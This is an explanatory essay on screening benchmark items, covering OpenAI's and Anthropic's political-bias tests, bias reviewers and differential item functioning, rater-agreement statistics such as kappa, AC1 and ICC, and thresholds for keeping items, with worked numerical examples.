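OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025, and Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* in November 2025. Both present tests of political bias that focus mainly on American politics. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes in more detail how the company built its prompts.

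| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 500 prompts | 1,350 pairs of prompts |
| Topics | 100, from party platforms and cultural issues | 150, within 60 broad categories |
| Variation within a topic | Five questions, from charged liberal to charged conservative | Two opposing positions, across nine types of task |
| What the grader looks for | Five kinds of bias, such as stating political opinions as the model's own | Equally helpful answers to both sides, refusals, and mention of opposing views |
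| Main grader | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Outside raters who screened the prompts | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI's five questions on a topic differ in more than slant. On the US border with Mexico, the charged liberal prompt condemns "racist border militarization", while the charged conservative one proposes using the military. The two milder prompts also differ in content. One asks why conservatives oppose immigrants from the south, and the other asks about the biggest costs of an open border, which assumes the border is open.

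One of OpenAI's main results was that strongly charged liberal prompts pulled its models further from objectivity than strongly charged conservative ones did. The models may lean towards liberal users, or the liberal prompts may be more provocative. To help separate these explanations, outside raters, both liberal and conservative, could have rated how charged each prompt was without seeing the company's labels. OpenAI could then have compared only prompts that were rated equally charged.

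Anthropic's pairs are more closely matched because both sides get the same kind of request, such as a persuasive essay or a funny story. The grader reads both answers and decides whether one is better or they are similarly helpful. But similar help is a fair standard only if the cases for both positions are similarly strong. If the evidence strongly favours one position, a model that reports it accurately may write a weaker essay for the other and lose credit for even-handedness. Raters could check for this by asking whether informed people disagree about each topic.

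Anthropic and OpenAI both consulted people, but not about their test prompts. In Anthropic's human comparison, graders judged pairs of answers and agreed with one another 85% of the time. According to *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum about how ChatGPT behaves in real conversations. Anthropic released its full set of prompts, so outsiders can inspect them.

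### What bias reviewers notice

Reviewers can do well when the flaws are known in advance. In *Evaluating the accuracy of judgments obtained from item review committees*, Engelhard (1999) gave 75 items to 39 trained members of a working review committee. They looked for eight kinds of cultural flaw, such as unfairness to men or women, and eight kinds of technical flaw, such as factual error. Their accuracy ranged from 83% to 94%, and they were better at identifying the cultural flaws.

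These figures can overstate how well reviewers find flaws, because accuracy can include correct decisions to leave an item alone. If 60 of 75 items were free of a certain flaw, a reviewer who never objected would be 80% accurate. Engelhard also measured accuracy against classifications made in advance, so a flaw that nobody had classified couldn't count as a miss.

Ordinary reviews seem to be harder. *An Examination of Common Sensitivity Review Practices in Test Development* (Golubovich, Grand and colleagues, 2014) found only modest agreement among expert reviewers about which items were insensitive. The cases were mostly subtle, and some reviewers had received no training. Modest agreement is another reason to investigate a lone objection before dismissing it.

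A review panel needs skilled reviewers as well as varied ones. In *The detection and influence of problematic item content in ability tests* (2013), Grand, Golubovich and colleagues tested student reviewers and separated their skill at recognising insensitive items from their general readiness to object. Demographic background predicted good reviewing less well than other individual differences did. Planted items can identify skilled reviewers, but those reviewers can still miss problems that depend on local knowledge, such as what chrysanthemums mean in a country they have never visited.

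School tests often avoid upsetting topics altogether, since distress can affect a child's score for reasons unrelated to the subject. The Center for Applied Linguistics (CAL, 2018) works with people who know the test takers to list sensitive topics for its language tests, and later sends the items to external reviewers. AI benchmarks shouldn't copy such lists automatically, because users raise topics like grief and racism with models, and developers may need items about them. Raters should object if an item treats its topic in a demeaning way, and developers should warn raters about what they will be reading.

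### Comparing reviewers with test results

Testing organisations can check reviewers' judgements against people's answers by looking for differential item functioning (DIF). An item shows DIF when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Analysts usually estimate ability from the total test score. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) traces the idea of DIF to a 1979 definition by Scheuneman.

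Matching people by ability is essential. Suppose 40% of weaker students and 80% of stronger students answer an item correctly, whichever group they belong to. If group A has 80 weaker and 20 stronger students, 48% of its members answer correctly. If group B has 20 weaker and 80 stronger students, 72% do. The groups differ by 24 points, yet the item shows no DIF. *Checking Equity*, a tutorial on the method, warns that groups can differ in total score even when no item is biased.

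Now suppose that among students with the same total score, 80 of 100 in group B answer correctly but only 60 of 100 in group A. The odds of success are 80 to 20 in B and 60 to 40 in A, so the odds ratio is 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.67. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the results from all ability levels into one ratio, α. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, give the usual conversion:

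> DIF = −2.35 × ln(α)

Here the result is about −2.3, and the minus sign means the item favours group B, the reference group. Analysts call a value negligible if it is between −1 and 1, and large if its absolute value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

Even large DIF doesn't prove bias. Gierl and colleagues distinguish item bias, where something irrelevant makes the item harder for one group, from item impact, where the groups differ in the knowledge the test is meant to measure. When a statistical test finds DIF, people still have to decide which of these caused it.

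Reviewers often can't explain why statistical methods flag an item. Gierl and colleagues compared large samples of English-speaking and French-speaking pupils who had taken the same province-wide sixth-grade tests. Three statistical methods flagged 7 mathematics items and 26 social studies items. Three reviewers then compared the original English with an English retranslation of the French. They traced 2 of the mathematics items and 6 of the social studies items to translation, or 8 of 33 (24%). The reviewers were looking only for translation differences, so the other 25 items may have had different faults or none.

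Grand and colleagues started with items that had insensitive content. These items showed no DIF between men and women, and test takers didn't react badly to them. Reviewers who flag such an item may be right that it is demeaning even if it has no effect on scores. The form should therefore record offence and unfair difficulty separately, because DIF can test only claims of unfair difficulty.

Maeda and Lu's data suggest why reviewers struggle to explain DIF. They studied about 42,000 mathematics and English items whose writers had followed guidelines for avoiding bias. About 6% still showed at least intermediate DIF between girls and boys, with slightly more items favouring girls. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from an item's text, and the predictions accounted for 4% to 32% of the variation, depending on the groups compared. The predictions might have been better if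 the researchers had included the reading or listening passages that went with 37% of the items. Many of the words linked to DIF came from topics that the tests were supposed to cover, so reviewers who search such items for an unfair phrase may not find one because the items may not contain any.

Few benchmark developers have enough test takers to run a DIF analysis. Maeda and Lu excluded items with fewer than 100 test takers in either group, and on average more than 1,300 girls and 1,300 boys had answered each item. The 14 people in the NICE comparison are far too few, and a handful of AI models can't substitute for groups of people. A team with some money could collect answers from a few hundred people in each of two countries on the items that raters found most doubtful. Without those answers, a team has to rely on reviewers and mirrored items.

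### The dispute over neutrality

Some researchers doubt that neutrality should be the aim of a bias review. Randall (2023) argues that the usual reviews of educational tests miss the opportunity to disrupt racist assumptions, and that reviewers should actively oppose them. On this view, a panel that removes offensive words but accepts the test's definition of competence leaves the more important bias in place. Rodriguez and Thurlow also write that what counts as evidence is "value laden and culture bound."

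Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that very different measures of it might give different results. Even the reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity don't score 0 on its own scale, where 0 means no bias.

Developers can reply that imperfect neutrality is still useful if they state the standard and measure how far items depart from it. For example, they could adopt the rule that no reference answer may depend on whether adult children owe their parents care. Raters who disagree about that duty can still agree that a reference answer containing "a son's place is near his mother" breaks the rule.

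This reply is convincing when people disagree about how to apply a standard, but not when they disagree about which standard to use. Randall could accept that an item follows every rule and still object to the rules. OpenAI's case shows why it matters who writes the rules, because the company set the standard of objectivity, wrote the prompts, supplied the grader and built the models under test. Developers can make that power easier to challenge by having people with opposing views review the standard before anyone writes items, and by publishing the objections they overruled.

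## Measuring how far the raters agree

Developers often report a single number for how well their raters agreed. That number may measure either how closely the raters' scores match or how reliably the scores distinguish between items, and a panel can do well on one measure but badly on the other.

In this invented example, Ana and Ben score one pool of five items for clarity, and Chen and Dana score a different pool.

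| Item | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Ana and Ben give the same score to three of their five items and never differ by more than a point. But Ana rates item 3 highest and Ben rates item 2 highest, so their scores don't help identify the better items. Chen and Dana never give the same score, yet they rank their items in the same order.

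Developers who want to find the weakest items would learn more from Chen and Dana. But Dana's severity matters when the pass mark is fixed. If an item needs 3.5 to pass, Chen passes items 3 and 4, while Dana passes only item 4.

### Four measures for pass-or-fail verdicts

Suppose two raters each judge the same 100 items and pass nearly all of them.

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
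| Rater A passes | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A fails | 4 | 2 |

Percent agreement is the share of items with matching verdicts, here (90 + 2) ÷ 100 = 92%. It is easy to understand, but two raters who pass almost everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the items.

Cohen's kappa allows for this:

> Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if they kept their pass rates but their verdicts were unrelated. Each passes 94% of the items, so by chance both would pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% and both would fail 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. Chance agreement is therefore 88.72%, and kappa is (0.920 − 0.8872) ÷ (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

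Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different estimate of chance. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) gives the version for two raters and two verdicts:

> Chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average of the two pass rates

Here that is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 11.3%, so AC1 is (0.920 − 0.113) ÷ (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

> Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

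To find the expected disagreement, analysts pool all 200 verdicts and calculate how often two drawn at random would differ, which here is 11.3% of the time. The raters actually differed on 8% of the items, so alpha is 1 − 0.080 ÷ 0.113, or about 0.29. With two raters and no missing verdicts, alpha is usually close to kappa, but alpha also works with more raters and with missing verdicts.

### The intraclass correlation for scores

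When raters give scores instead of verdicts, analysts can divide the variation in the scores into parts. Some comes from differences between items and some from differences in the raters' severity. The rest is residual variation, such as one rater's particular dislike of one item. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share that comes from the items:

> ICC for one rater = item variance ÷ (item variance + rater variance + residual variance)
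>
> ICC for the average of k raters = item variance ÷ (item variance + (rater variance + residual variance) ÷ k)

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation from Stanford AIMS Lab, bases its account of benchmark scores on the same idea, with the models under test in place of the items.

For Chen and Dana, the one-rater ICC is 0.72. It would be 1 without the constant one-point gap between their scores. Some researchers use a "consistency" version of the ICC that ignores such gaps. That version suits ranking items, but the formula above is right for a fixed pass mark. For Ana and Ben, the estimate is −0.33, which analysts read as zero because a true share can't be negative.

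If a single rater's ICC is 0.20, the average of ten similar raters' scores has an ICC of about 0.71. A paper that reports an ICC should therefore specify whether it is for a single rater or for the average.

### Choosing a measure

| Ratings | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two raters, pass or fail | Kappa and AC1, with the full two-by-two table |
| Three or more raters, unordered categories | Krippendorff's alpha or Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for larger panels |
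| Two raters, ordered scores such as 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa, or AC2, the weighted version of AC1 |
| Ordered scores with some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha with ordinal weights |
| Scores that the developers will average | ICC for the average, with the number of raters |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close. With the quadratic weights in *PrivDev* (2026), a one-point gap on a five-point scale gets 94% of the credit for a match, a two-point gap gets 75% and a four-point gap gets none. Ordinary kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as no closer than a 1 and a 5. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), raters scored how easily people could access and run each model. Their disagreements were all a single level apart, and weighted kappa was 0.91, higher than ordinary kappa.

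Many papers translate their coefficient into a word, but the word depends on the scale they choose. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) lists different labels for kappa and alpha, so 0.65 is "substantial" as a kappa but "unreliable" as an alpha. As an ICC, it would be "moderate" on the scale in *Automatic item generation for personality situational judgment tests with large language models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). If we use the kappa labels for both coefficients, the two raters of the 100 items have "fair" agreement by kappa and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1. These words add nothing to the number, and none of the scales takes account of how serious a wrong verdict would be.

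### When nearly every item passes

The gap between 0.29 and 0.91 is an example of the kappa paradox, in which kappa is low even though the raters nearly always agree. Item screening is especially prone to it because most items that reach a panel are acceptable.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) encountered the paradox in a similar task in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They asked 45 scientists to judge individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers published in *Nature* and related journals. Two scientists independently judged the same 908 criticisms, deciding whether each was correct and, if so, how significant it was. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, they also decided whether the evidence was sufficient.

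| Judgement | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented 100 items | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Is the criticism correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? (three levels) | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

AC1 and kappa rank the three real judgements in opposite orders. By AC1, the scientists agreed most about evidence and least about significance. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement about evidence was about 86% for kappa and 14% for AC1. Kim and colleagues treat AC1 as their main coefficient because the verdicts were so lopsided, but they print all three figures, so readers can see the discrepancy.

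### The case for replacing kappa

When failures are rare, kappa is a poor basis for judging a panel because a single verdict can change it sharply. In the invented example, if rater A had passed one of the items that both raters failed, agreement would have dropped only from 92% to 91%, but kappa would have dropped from 0.29 to 0.13.

Kappa can also be uninformative. If only one of two raters passes every item, kappa is exactly 0, because observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other rater's pass rate. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms from AI described on social media, reports kappas of 0.000 for this reason. The geospatial study gives a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which its raters agreed about all 14 models. If they gave every model the same score, kappa was 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

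Another complaint is that kappa depends on the mix of items. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which had annotators check information extracted from court rulings, found the kappa paradox (low kappa despite high agreement) in quality ratings that were nearly all the same. But weighted kappa was 0.91 or 0.85, depending on the weights, for a count that varied widely. This dependence makes it hard to compare kappas from two benchmarks with different shares of faulty items.

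### The case against replacing it

AC1 avoids these problems by assuming very little chance agreement when nearly everything passes. If the two raters each chose six items to fail by drawing lots, they would still agree on about 88.7% of the items. Kappa would correctly be about 0, but AC1 would be about 0.87. An AC1 of 0.91 is therefore only slightly better than random choice would produce at the same pass rates.

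In the screening of *BanTMedQA* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions in Bangla, two raters each approved 95.0% of the question-answer pairs. They agreed on 90.4%. AC1 was 0.894, almost the same as the 0.895 expected if both raters had approved 95% at random, and kappa was −0.011. *BanTMedQA* reports AC1 but does not claim high chance-corrected agreement. It also notes that pairs stayed in the dataset only if both raters approved them, so disagreement removed pairs instead of letting doubtful ones through.

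*AnyGroundBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find described events in video, is less cautious. It calls its decisions about which items were acceptable "highly reliable" after a second annotator checked them, with 91% agreement and an AC1 of 0.879. It gives no kappa or table of verdicts for these checks, so readers can't tell whether the two annotators rejected the same items.

*RupeeBias* (2026), a study of bias in financial advice, uses another substitute called PABAK. For two categories, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus one, so 92% becomes 0.84. It adds no information to the percentage. For the same percent agreement, PABAK also rises with the number of categories on the form, so 80% agreement gives 0.60 with two categories and 0.75 with five.

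Developers screen items to find the faulty ones, so agreement on failures matters more than agreement on passes. In the invented example, each rater failed six items, but they had only two of these in common. Kappa is low because of this disagreement, which AC1 obscures. But the low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are careless, because six failures each are too few to show whether they can recognise a fault.

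Planted faults can supply the missing evidence. Suppose the pool also includes 20 deliberately faulty items. Both raters catch 16 of them, and each catches two that the other misses. Over all 120 items, agreement falls slightly to 90%, but kappa rises to 0.69 because the raters had more chances to fail an item, not because they improved. Developers should publish the results for planted and real items separately, since planted faults that are too obvious would raise kappa without proving much.

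Kappa and AC1 measure different things here, and neither is a good summary alone. The two-by-two table takes up hardly more space than they do, and readers can calculate every coefficient in this dispute from it.

### What the coefficient of variation leaves out

NICE reports the coefficient of variation (CV) of its item ratings, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The CV makes sense for quantities with a true zero, such as the time a rater takes to answer. A rating scale has no true zero, so the CV depends on how the developers number the points.

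The coefficient of variation (CV) depends on how the scale is numbered, even when the raters' opinions are the same. If nine raters score an item 5 and one scores it 1, the mean is 4.6, the standard deviation is 1.26 and the CV is 27%. If the form numbered the same five points from 0 to 4, the mean would be 3.6 and the CV would be 35%. If the scale ran from 1 for the best score to 5 for the worst, the CV would be 90%.

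Qi and colleagues compared the average CV for their framework with a threshold of 30%. This item would meet that threshold on the 1-to-5 scale, even though one rater gave it the lowest possible score, but would not meet it on the 0-to-4 scale.

The CV also falls as the mean rises. With a standard deviation of 0.75, the CV is 25% for an item with a mean of 3 and 17% for an item with a mean of 4.4. Low CVs in a pool of highly rated items therefore partly reflect the high ratings. The standard deviation avoids both problems, but it measures only how much raters differ about one item, not whether they distinguish good items from bad ones.

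### Estimating reliability from the NICE table

Qi and colleagues don't report the reliability of their item ratings, but their table of final scores allows a rough estimate. The 12 social perception items have a mean validity score of 4.4, with a standard deviation of 0.35 and an average CV of 17%.

1. Multiplying 17% by 4.4 gives the typical standard deviation among raters of the same item, about 0.75. Its square, the variance, is 0.56.
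2. If ten raters scored each item, chance differences among them would give the item averages a variance of 0.56 ÷ 10 = 0.056. The observed variance is 0.35² = 0.1225, which leaves about 0.067 for real differences between items.
3. The reliability of one rater is 0.067 ÷ (0.067 + 0.56), or about 0.11. The reliability of the average of ten is 0.067 ÷ 0.1225, or about 0.54.

So about half the variation in the ten-rater averages reflects differences between items. The same method gives very different results for two other dimensions.

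| Validity ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Average CV | Estimate for one rater | Estimate for ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 4.2 | 0.53 | 22% | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| Social perception | 4.4 | 0.35 | 17% | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Self-consistency | 4.6 | 0.13 | 12% | 0 | 0 |

The self-consistency items, which test whether a model keeps a stable personality, had the lowest coefficient of variation (CV) but also the lowest reliability. Raters differed least about these items, but the items' average ratings were even closer together than chance differences among raters would predict. The communication ratings were more scattered but distinguished best between items.

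A reliability of zero means only that the final scores give no grounds for calling one self-consistency item better than another, not that the items are bad. The writers had revised weak items until they passed, which removed many of the differences raters could have detected. The raters' first scores, from before the revisions, would be a fairer test of the panel.

The most important assumption behind these estimates is that the published standard deviation describes how much the items' averages differ. It can't describe the spread of all the individual ratings, because raters of the same item already differ by about 0.75. But it could describe how much the raters' own averages differ, in which case the calculation would measure severity rather than reliability.

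The method also assumes that ten raters scored every item and that their average CV fairly represents the spread. It counts differences in how strictly raters score as noise. If the same ten people rated all the items, a strict rater would lower every average equally, so the scores would rank the items better than the estimate suggests. If differences in strictness caused 30% of the spread among raters, the ten-rater figure for ranking would rise from 0.54 to about 0.68 for social perception but stay at zero for self-consistency.

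The 0.54 is also imprecise because it comes from only 12 items. A rough 95% interval runs from near 0 to about 0.85, so the table can't show whether the NICE ratings are reliable.

### Strict raters and weak items

An item can get a low average because it is weak or because it happened to get strict raters. L2-Bench, a benchmark of planning and teaching tasks for English as a second language, shows how much rater strictness can matter. Edgell and colleagues had 221 practitioners from 45 countries give 1,447 ratings to 474 items, about three per item. They rated how authentic each task was and how adequate its scoring criteria were, on scales from 1 to 5.

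Differences in raters' severity accounted for 27% of the variance in the authenticity ratings and 33% in the criteria ratings, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 points in both cases. If different groups of three rate two equally good items, severity alone will typically make the averages differ by about 0.3 points. Having the same people rate every item removes this problem, and a statistical model can adjust for it if the raters' sets of items overlap enough.

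The analysis by Edgell and colleagues doesn't show that practitioners recognised a shared level of quality, because their model has a term for raters but none for items. The ICCs they report, 0.27 and 0.33, are the raters' share of the variance, so a higher value means a bigger problem with severity. Edgell and colleagues treat the remaining 67% to 73% as evidence of shared recognition, but it combines item quality with random error. It would be just as large if each practitioner had scored the items at random and then added or subtracted a personal amount for severity. To measure item quality, the model would also need a term for items.

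The practitioners also judged whether answers to the tasks met each scoring criterion. Agreement on these pass-or-fail verdicts was 89.8%, but alpha was only 0.362, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 84%. Edgell and colleagues argue that experts can reasonably disagree about teaching and that their disagreement is informative. That is plausible, but careless reading can also produce a low alpha. Written reasons, or a second rating by the same people some weeks later, would help to tell the two apart.

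Li and colleagues report ICCs for ratings of the test items themselves. They had language models write questions for a personality test, each with a situation and four possible reactions. Seven doctoral students rated the generated questions along with questions from an existing German test. The ICCs for the average of the seven raters ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, depending on the criterion, which corresponds to only about 0.13 to 0.23 for a single rater.

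The lowest ICC was for how many of the four reactions were plausible. Most questions scored close to the maximum of 4 on this criterion, so there was little difference between them for the raters to detect. This criterion also had the lowest ICC, 0.54, in a second study with 200 new questions. The first study included translated questions that many raters found unsuitable for China, which probably raised its other ICCs. A panel that can distinguish very bad items from good ones may still be unable to distinguish good items from slightly better ones.

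More concrete criteria can help raters agree. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two language models graded answers to research questions on four criteria. They agreed most on whether an answer combined at least two papers (ICC = 0.81), the only criterion with a countable definition, and least on the most general criterion.

### Why agreement doesn't show that raters are right

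Raters who all overlook the same wrong reference answer still agree perfectly, and a panel with higher agreement can find fewer faulty items. Suppose 10 of 100 items are faulty, and two panels of two raters screen them all without objecting to a sound item. Both raters on the first panel catch the same two faulty items, so they agree on every verdict and kappa is 1. Each rater on the second panel catches six faulty items, but they have only three in common, so agreement is 94% and kappa is 0.47. The second panel has nevertheless found nine of the ten faulty items, compared with two for the first.

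Developers who aim for a high agreement coefficient may choose raters with similar training, who are more likely to miss the same faults. Planted faults or an independent check of the answers provide better evidence that raters are right than agreement does. Low agreement can still reveal a problem. If raters reach unrelated verdicts on items that clearly differ in quality, some of them must be wrong or applying the criteria differently.

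### What to publish

Raw ratings, with one row per rater per item, are the most useful thing developers can publish. Each row needs an anonymous rater code, the version of the item and the round of screening. Readers can then choose their own agreement coefficient, check for strict raters and see whether one person made most of the objections. If an item must stay secret to keep it out of training data, developers can release its ratings under a code number.

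The paper should also report how many items had more than one rater. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that only 82 of its 449 reviewed answers had more than one reviewer, and it treats its analysis of agreement as exploratory.

Every coefficient should have a confidence interval. For the invented example of 100 items, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval for kappa from about −0.07 to 0.65, so agreement could be no better than chance or well above it. Another method is the bootstrap, which *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) used on 104 app reviews that two people had classified. It drew 104 reviews at random, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa, repeating this process 5,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. In item screening, each draw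 should take an item with all of its ratings. The interval then shows how much the result depends on the choice of items, but not how much it would change with other raters.

The main coefficient should be calculated from the scores raters gave before any discussion, as in *RupeeBias* and *Move Fast and Mend Things*. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, two annotators independently judged 120 records of AI agents at work and agreed on one question only 65.0% of the time. Agreement in a second round was 74.2%. The paper reports the rounds separately and states that nobody repeated them to reach a target.

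## Setting the score an item must reach to be kept

Even when raters agree closely that an item deserves about 3.4 out of 5, developers still need a retention threshold, the score an item must reach to stay in the pool, to decide whether to keep it. The type of rule matters as much as the number, because an item with the same ratings can pass under one common rule and fail under another.

### Five common rules

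NICE uses the simplest rule, a minimum mean, which Qi and colleagues set at 3.5 out of 5 for each criterion.

The item content validity index (I-CVI) counts raters instead of averaging their scores:

> I-CVI = raters who give a favourable score ÷ all raters

The index is popular in nursing research, where the usual minimum is 0.78. Researchers who use it credit either a 1986 paper by Lynn or Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*

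Polit, Beck and Owen point out that the I-CVI makes no allowance for chance, and they convert it into a modified kappa:

> Modified kappa = (I-CVI − Pc) ÷ (1 − Pc)
>
> Pc = N! ÷ (A! × (N − A)!) × 0.5^N

Here N is the number of raters and A is the number who give a favourable score. Pc is the probability of getting exactly A favourable scores if every rater chose a score by tossing a coin. Researchers usually call a result above 0.74 "excellent".

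Lawshe proposed the content validity ratio (CVR) in 1975. Each rater calls an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary":

> CVR = (raters who choose "essential" − N ÷ 2) ÷ (N ÷ 2)

The wording suits a questionnaire in which each item covers a different part of a subject. It suits a benchmark less well, because a pool may hold a dozen scenes like the one about Sam, and none of them is essential.

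Aiken's V, from 1980, is the mean converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

> V = (mean rating − lowest possible rating) ÷ k, where k is the highest possible rating minus the lowest

A mean of 3.5 out of 5 gives a V of 0.625. Developers gain little from the conversion itself, but V comes with a confidence interval:

> Limits = [2nkV + z² ± z × √(4nkV(1 − V) + z²)] ÷ [2(nk + z²)]

Here n is the number of raters, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Developers keep an item only if the lower limit reaches their minimum. Merino Soto and Livia Segovia (2009), in *Intervalos de confianza asimétricos para el índice la validez de contenido*, suggest 0.50 as a lenient minimum and 0.70 as a stricter one.

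In their example, five raters give an item an average of 4.2 out of 5, so V is 0.80. They report a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.90, but the formula gives roughly that interval at 90% confidence, and 0.58 to 0.92 at 95%. With either interval, the item fails the stricter minimum despite its high average because five raters are too few. With the same average and 90% confidence, it would need about 14 raters to pass.

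### Thresholds based on chance and on convention

The thresholds for the CVR come from a chance model in which each rater tosses a coin to decide whether to call an item essential. The threshold is the smallest number of "essential" votes that a panel would reach or exceed no more than 5% of the time under this model.

Lawshe didn't report how his colleague Schipper had calculated the original table. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe's content validity ratio*, reconstructed the method and published exact values for panels of 5 to 40, including these:

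| Raters | "Essential" votes needed | CVR | Probability by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 3.1% |
| 9 | 8 | 0.78 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.80 | 1.1% |
| 12 | 10 | 0.67 | 1.9% |
| 13 | 10 | 0.54 | 4.6% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.50 | 2.1% |
| 40 | 26 | 0.30 | 4.0% |

Adding a rater can make it easier or harder for an item to pass. An item needs ten votes from a panel of either 12 or 13, but adding a tenth rater to a panel of nine raises the requirement from eight votes to nine.

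Ayre and Scally advise against the rival table in Wilson, Pan and Schumsky's 2012 paper, *Recalculation of the Critical Values for Lawshe's Content Validity Ratio*, because they found its values too low. The values came from a normal approximation without the usual correction for whole numbers of votes. The paper's separate exact calculation was one vote short at every panel size. With 15 raters, it gives 11 votes instead of the correct 12, and coin tosses would reach 11 votes 5.9% of the time.

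Researchers can also easily take the wrong value from a correct table. *Creation and Validation of the Major Pediatric Mitochondrial Cytopathies Minimum Data Set* (El Guessabi, Belayachi and colleagues, 2025) required a CVR of 0.33 from 16 experts rating what a registry of rare childhood diseases should record, but Ayre and Scally's table gives 0.50 for 16 raters. At 0.33, 11 votes are enough to keep an item, and 16 coin tosses would produce at least 11 heads about 10.5% of the time. *Validation of the Rosenberg Self-Esteem Scale among the Iranian adult population* (Ghasempour, Sharif-Nia and colleagues, 2025) used 0.56 for 12 experts, where the exact value is 0.67. This made no difference, because nine votes give 0.50 and ten give 0.67, so an item needed ten votes either way.

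Modified kappa uses the same coin-toss model, but its cut-off of 0.74 is only the point where a verbal label begins. The I-CVI minimum of 0.78 corresponds closely to that label. With ten raters, eight favourable scores give a modified kappa of 0.79, and seven give 0.66.

A fixed minimum of 0.78 protects against chance much better in large panels than in small ones. Five raters tossing coins would reach it 19% of the time, ten would 5.5% of the time and twenty 0.6%. With two raters, the I-CVI can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so both must approve, which would happen by coin toss a quarter of the time. Jan, Aljasser and colleagues (2026), in *Arabic translation, cultural adaptation, and preliminary validation of the International Olympic Committee*, used two raters and warn that such a small panel can inflate agreement. They also report values as low as 0.86, which two raters can't produce.

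Even a threshold based on chance is less demanding than it sounds, because inattentive raters tend to approve items more than half the time. If ten raters each gave a favourable score 80% of the time without reading the items, 68% of the items would reach an I-CVI of 0.78.

Qi and colleagues give no reason for the 3.5 cutoff in NICE. They call it "predefined", so they presumably didn't adjust it to suit the scores. It doesn't come from a chance model or a well-known convention, and none of the other four rules leads to it. The NICE form doesn't describe the five points of its scale in words, so we can't say what an item scoring 3.5 is like.

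### Two items with opposite verdicts

Suppose ten raters score two items, A and B, using the form from the earlier Sam item. On that form, 1 means another option fits the scene better than the reference answer, and 2 means another option fits equally well. Item A gets six 5s and four 2s, and item B gets eight 4s and two 1s. In the table, scores of 4 and 5 are favourable, and each favourable score counts as an "essential" vote for the CVR.

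| Rule | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 3.5 | 3.8, passes | 3.4, fails |
| I-CVI of at least 0.78 | 0.60, fails | 0.80, passes |
| Modified kappa above 0.74 | 0.50, fails | 0.79, passes |
| CVR of at least 0.80 | 0.20, fails | 0.60, fails |
| Aiken's V, lower 95% limit of at least 0.50 | 0.55, passes | 0.45, fails |

Developers who use a minimum mean keep item A, although four of the ten raters think it has two correct answers. Developers who use the I-CVI keep item B, although two raters think the reference answer is wrong. Someone should read the raters' comments on both items before adding either to a benchmark.

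The two rules disagree partly because an average treats every step on the scale as the same size. On this form, the step from 2 to 3 separates a faulty item from a usable one, while the step from 4 to 5 is a small improvement. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank items without fixing the distances between them, so we can't determine from the ratings which numbering is right. If a 5 were worth only 4.2, item A's mean would drop to 3.32 and item B would have the higher score.

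Averages are still useful for comparing items whose ratings have a similar spread, but developers should publish the full distribution with them. Aiken's V doesn't reflect the spread either, and its interval depends only on the mean and the number of raters. Item A's interval would be no narrower if eight raters had given it a 4 and two had given it a 3, even though no rater would then have reported a second correct answer.

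Counting favourable scores avoids the assumption of equal steps but loses information. If a 3 counts as unfavourable, an item with ten 3s and an item with ten 1s both have an I-CVI of 0. The wording of the scale also affects the count. In the study by Ghasempour and colleagues, a 3 meant "relevant but needs revision" and counted as favourable, so an item could have had an I-CVI of 1.00 even if all 12 experts had asked for changes to it.

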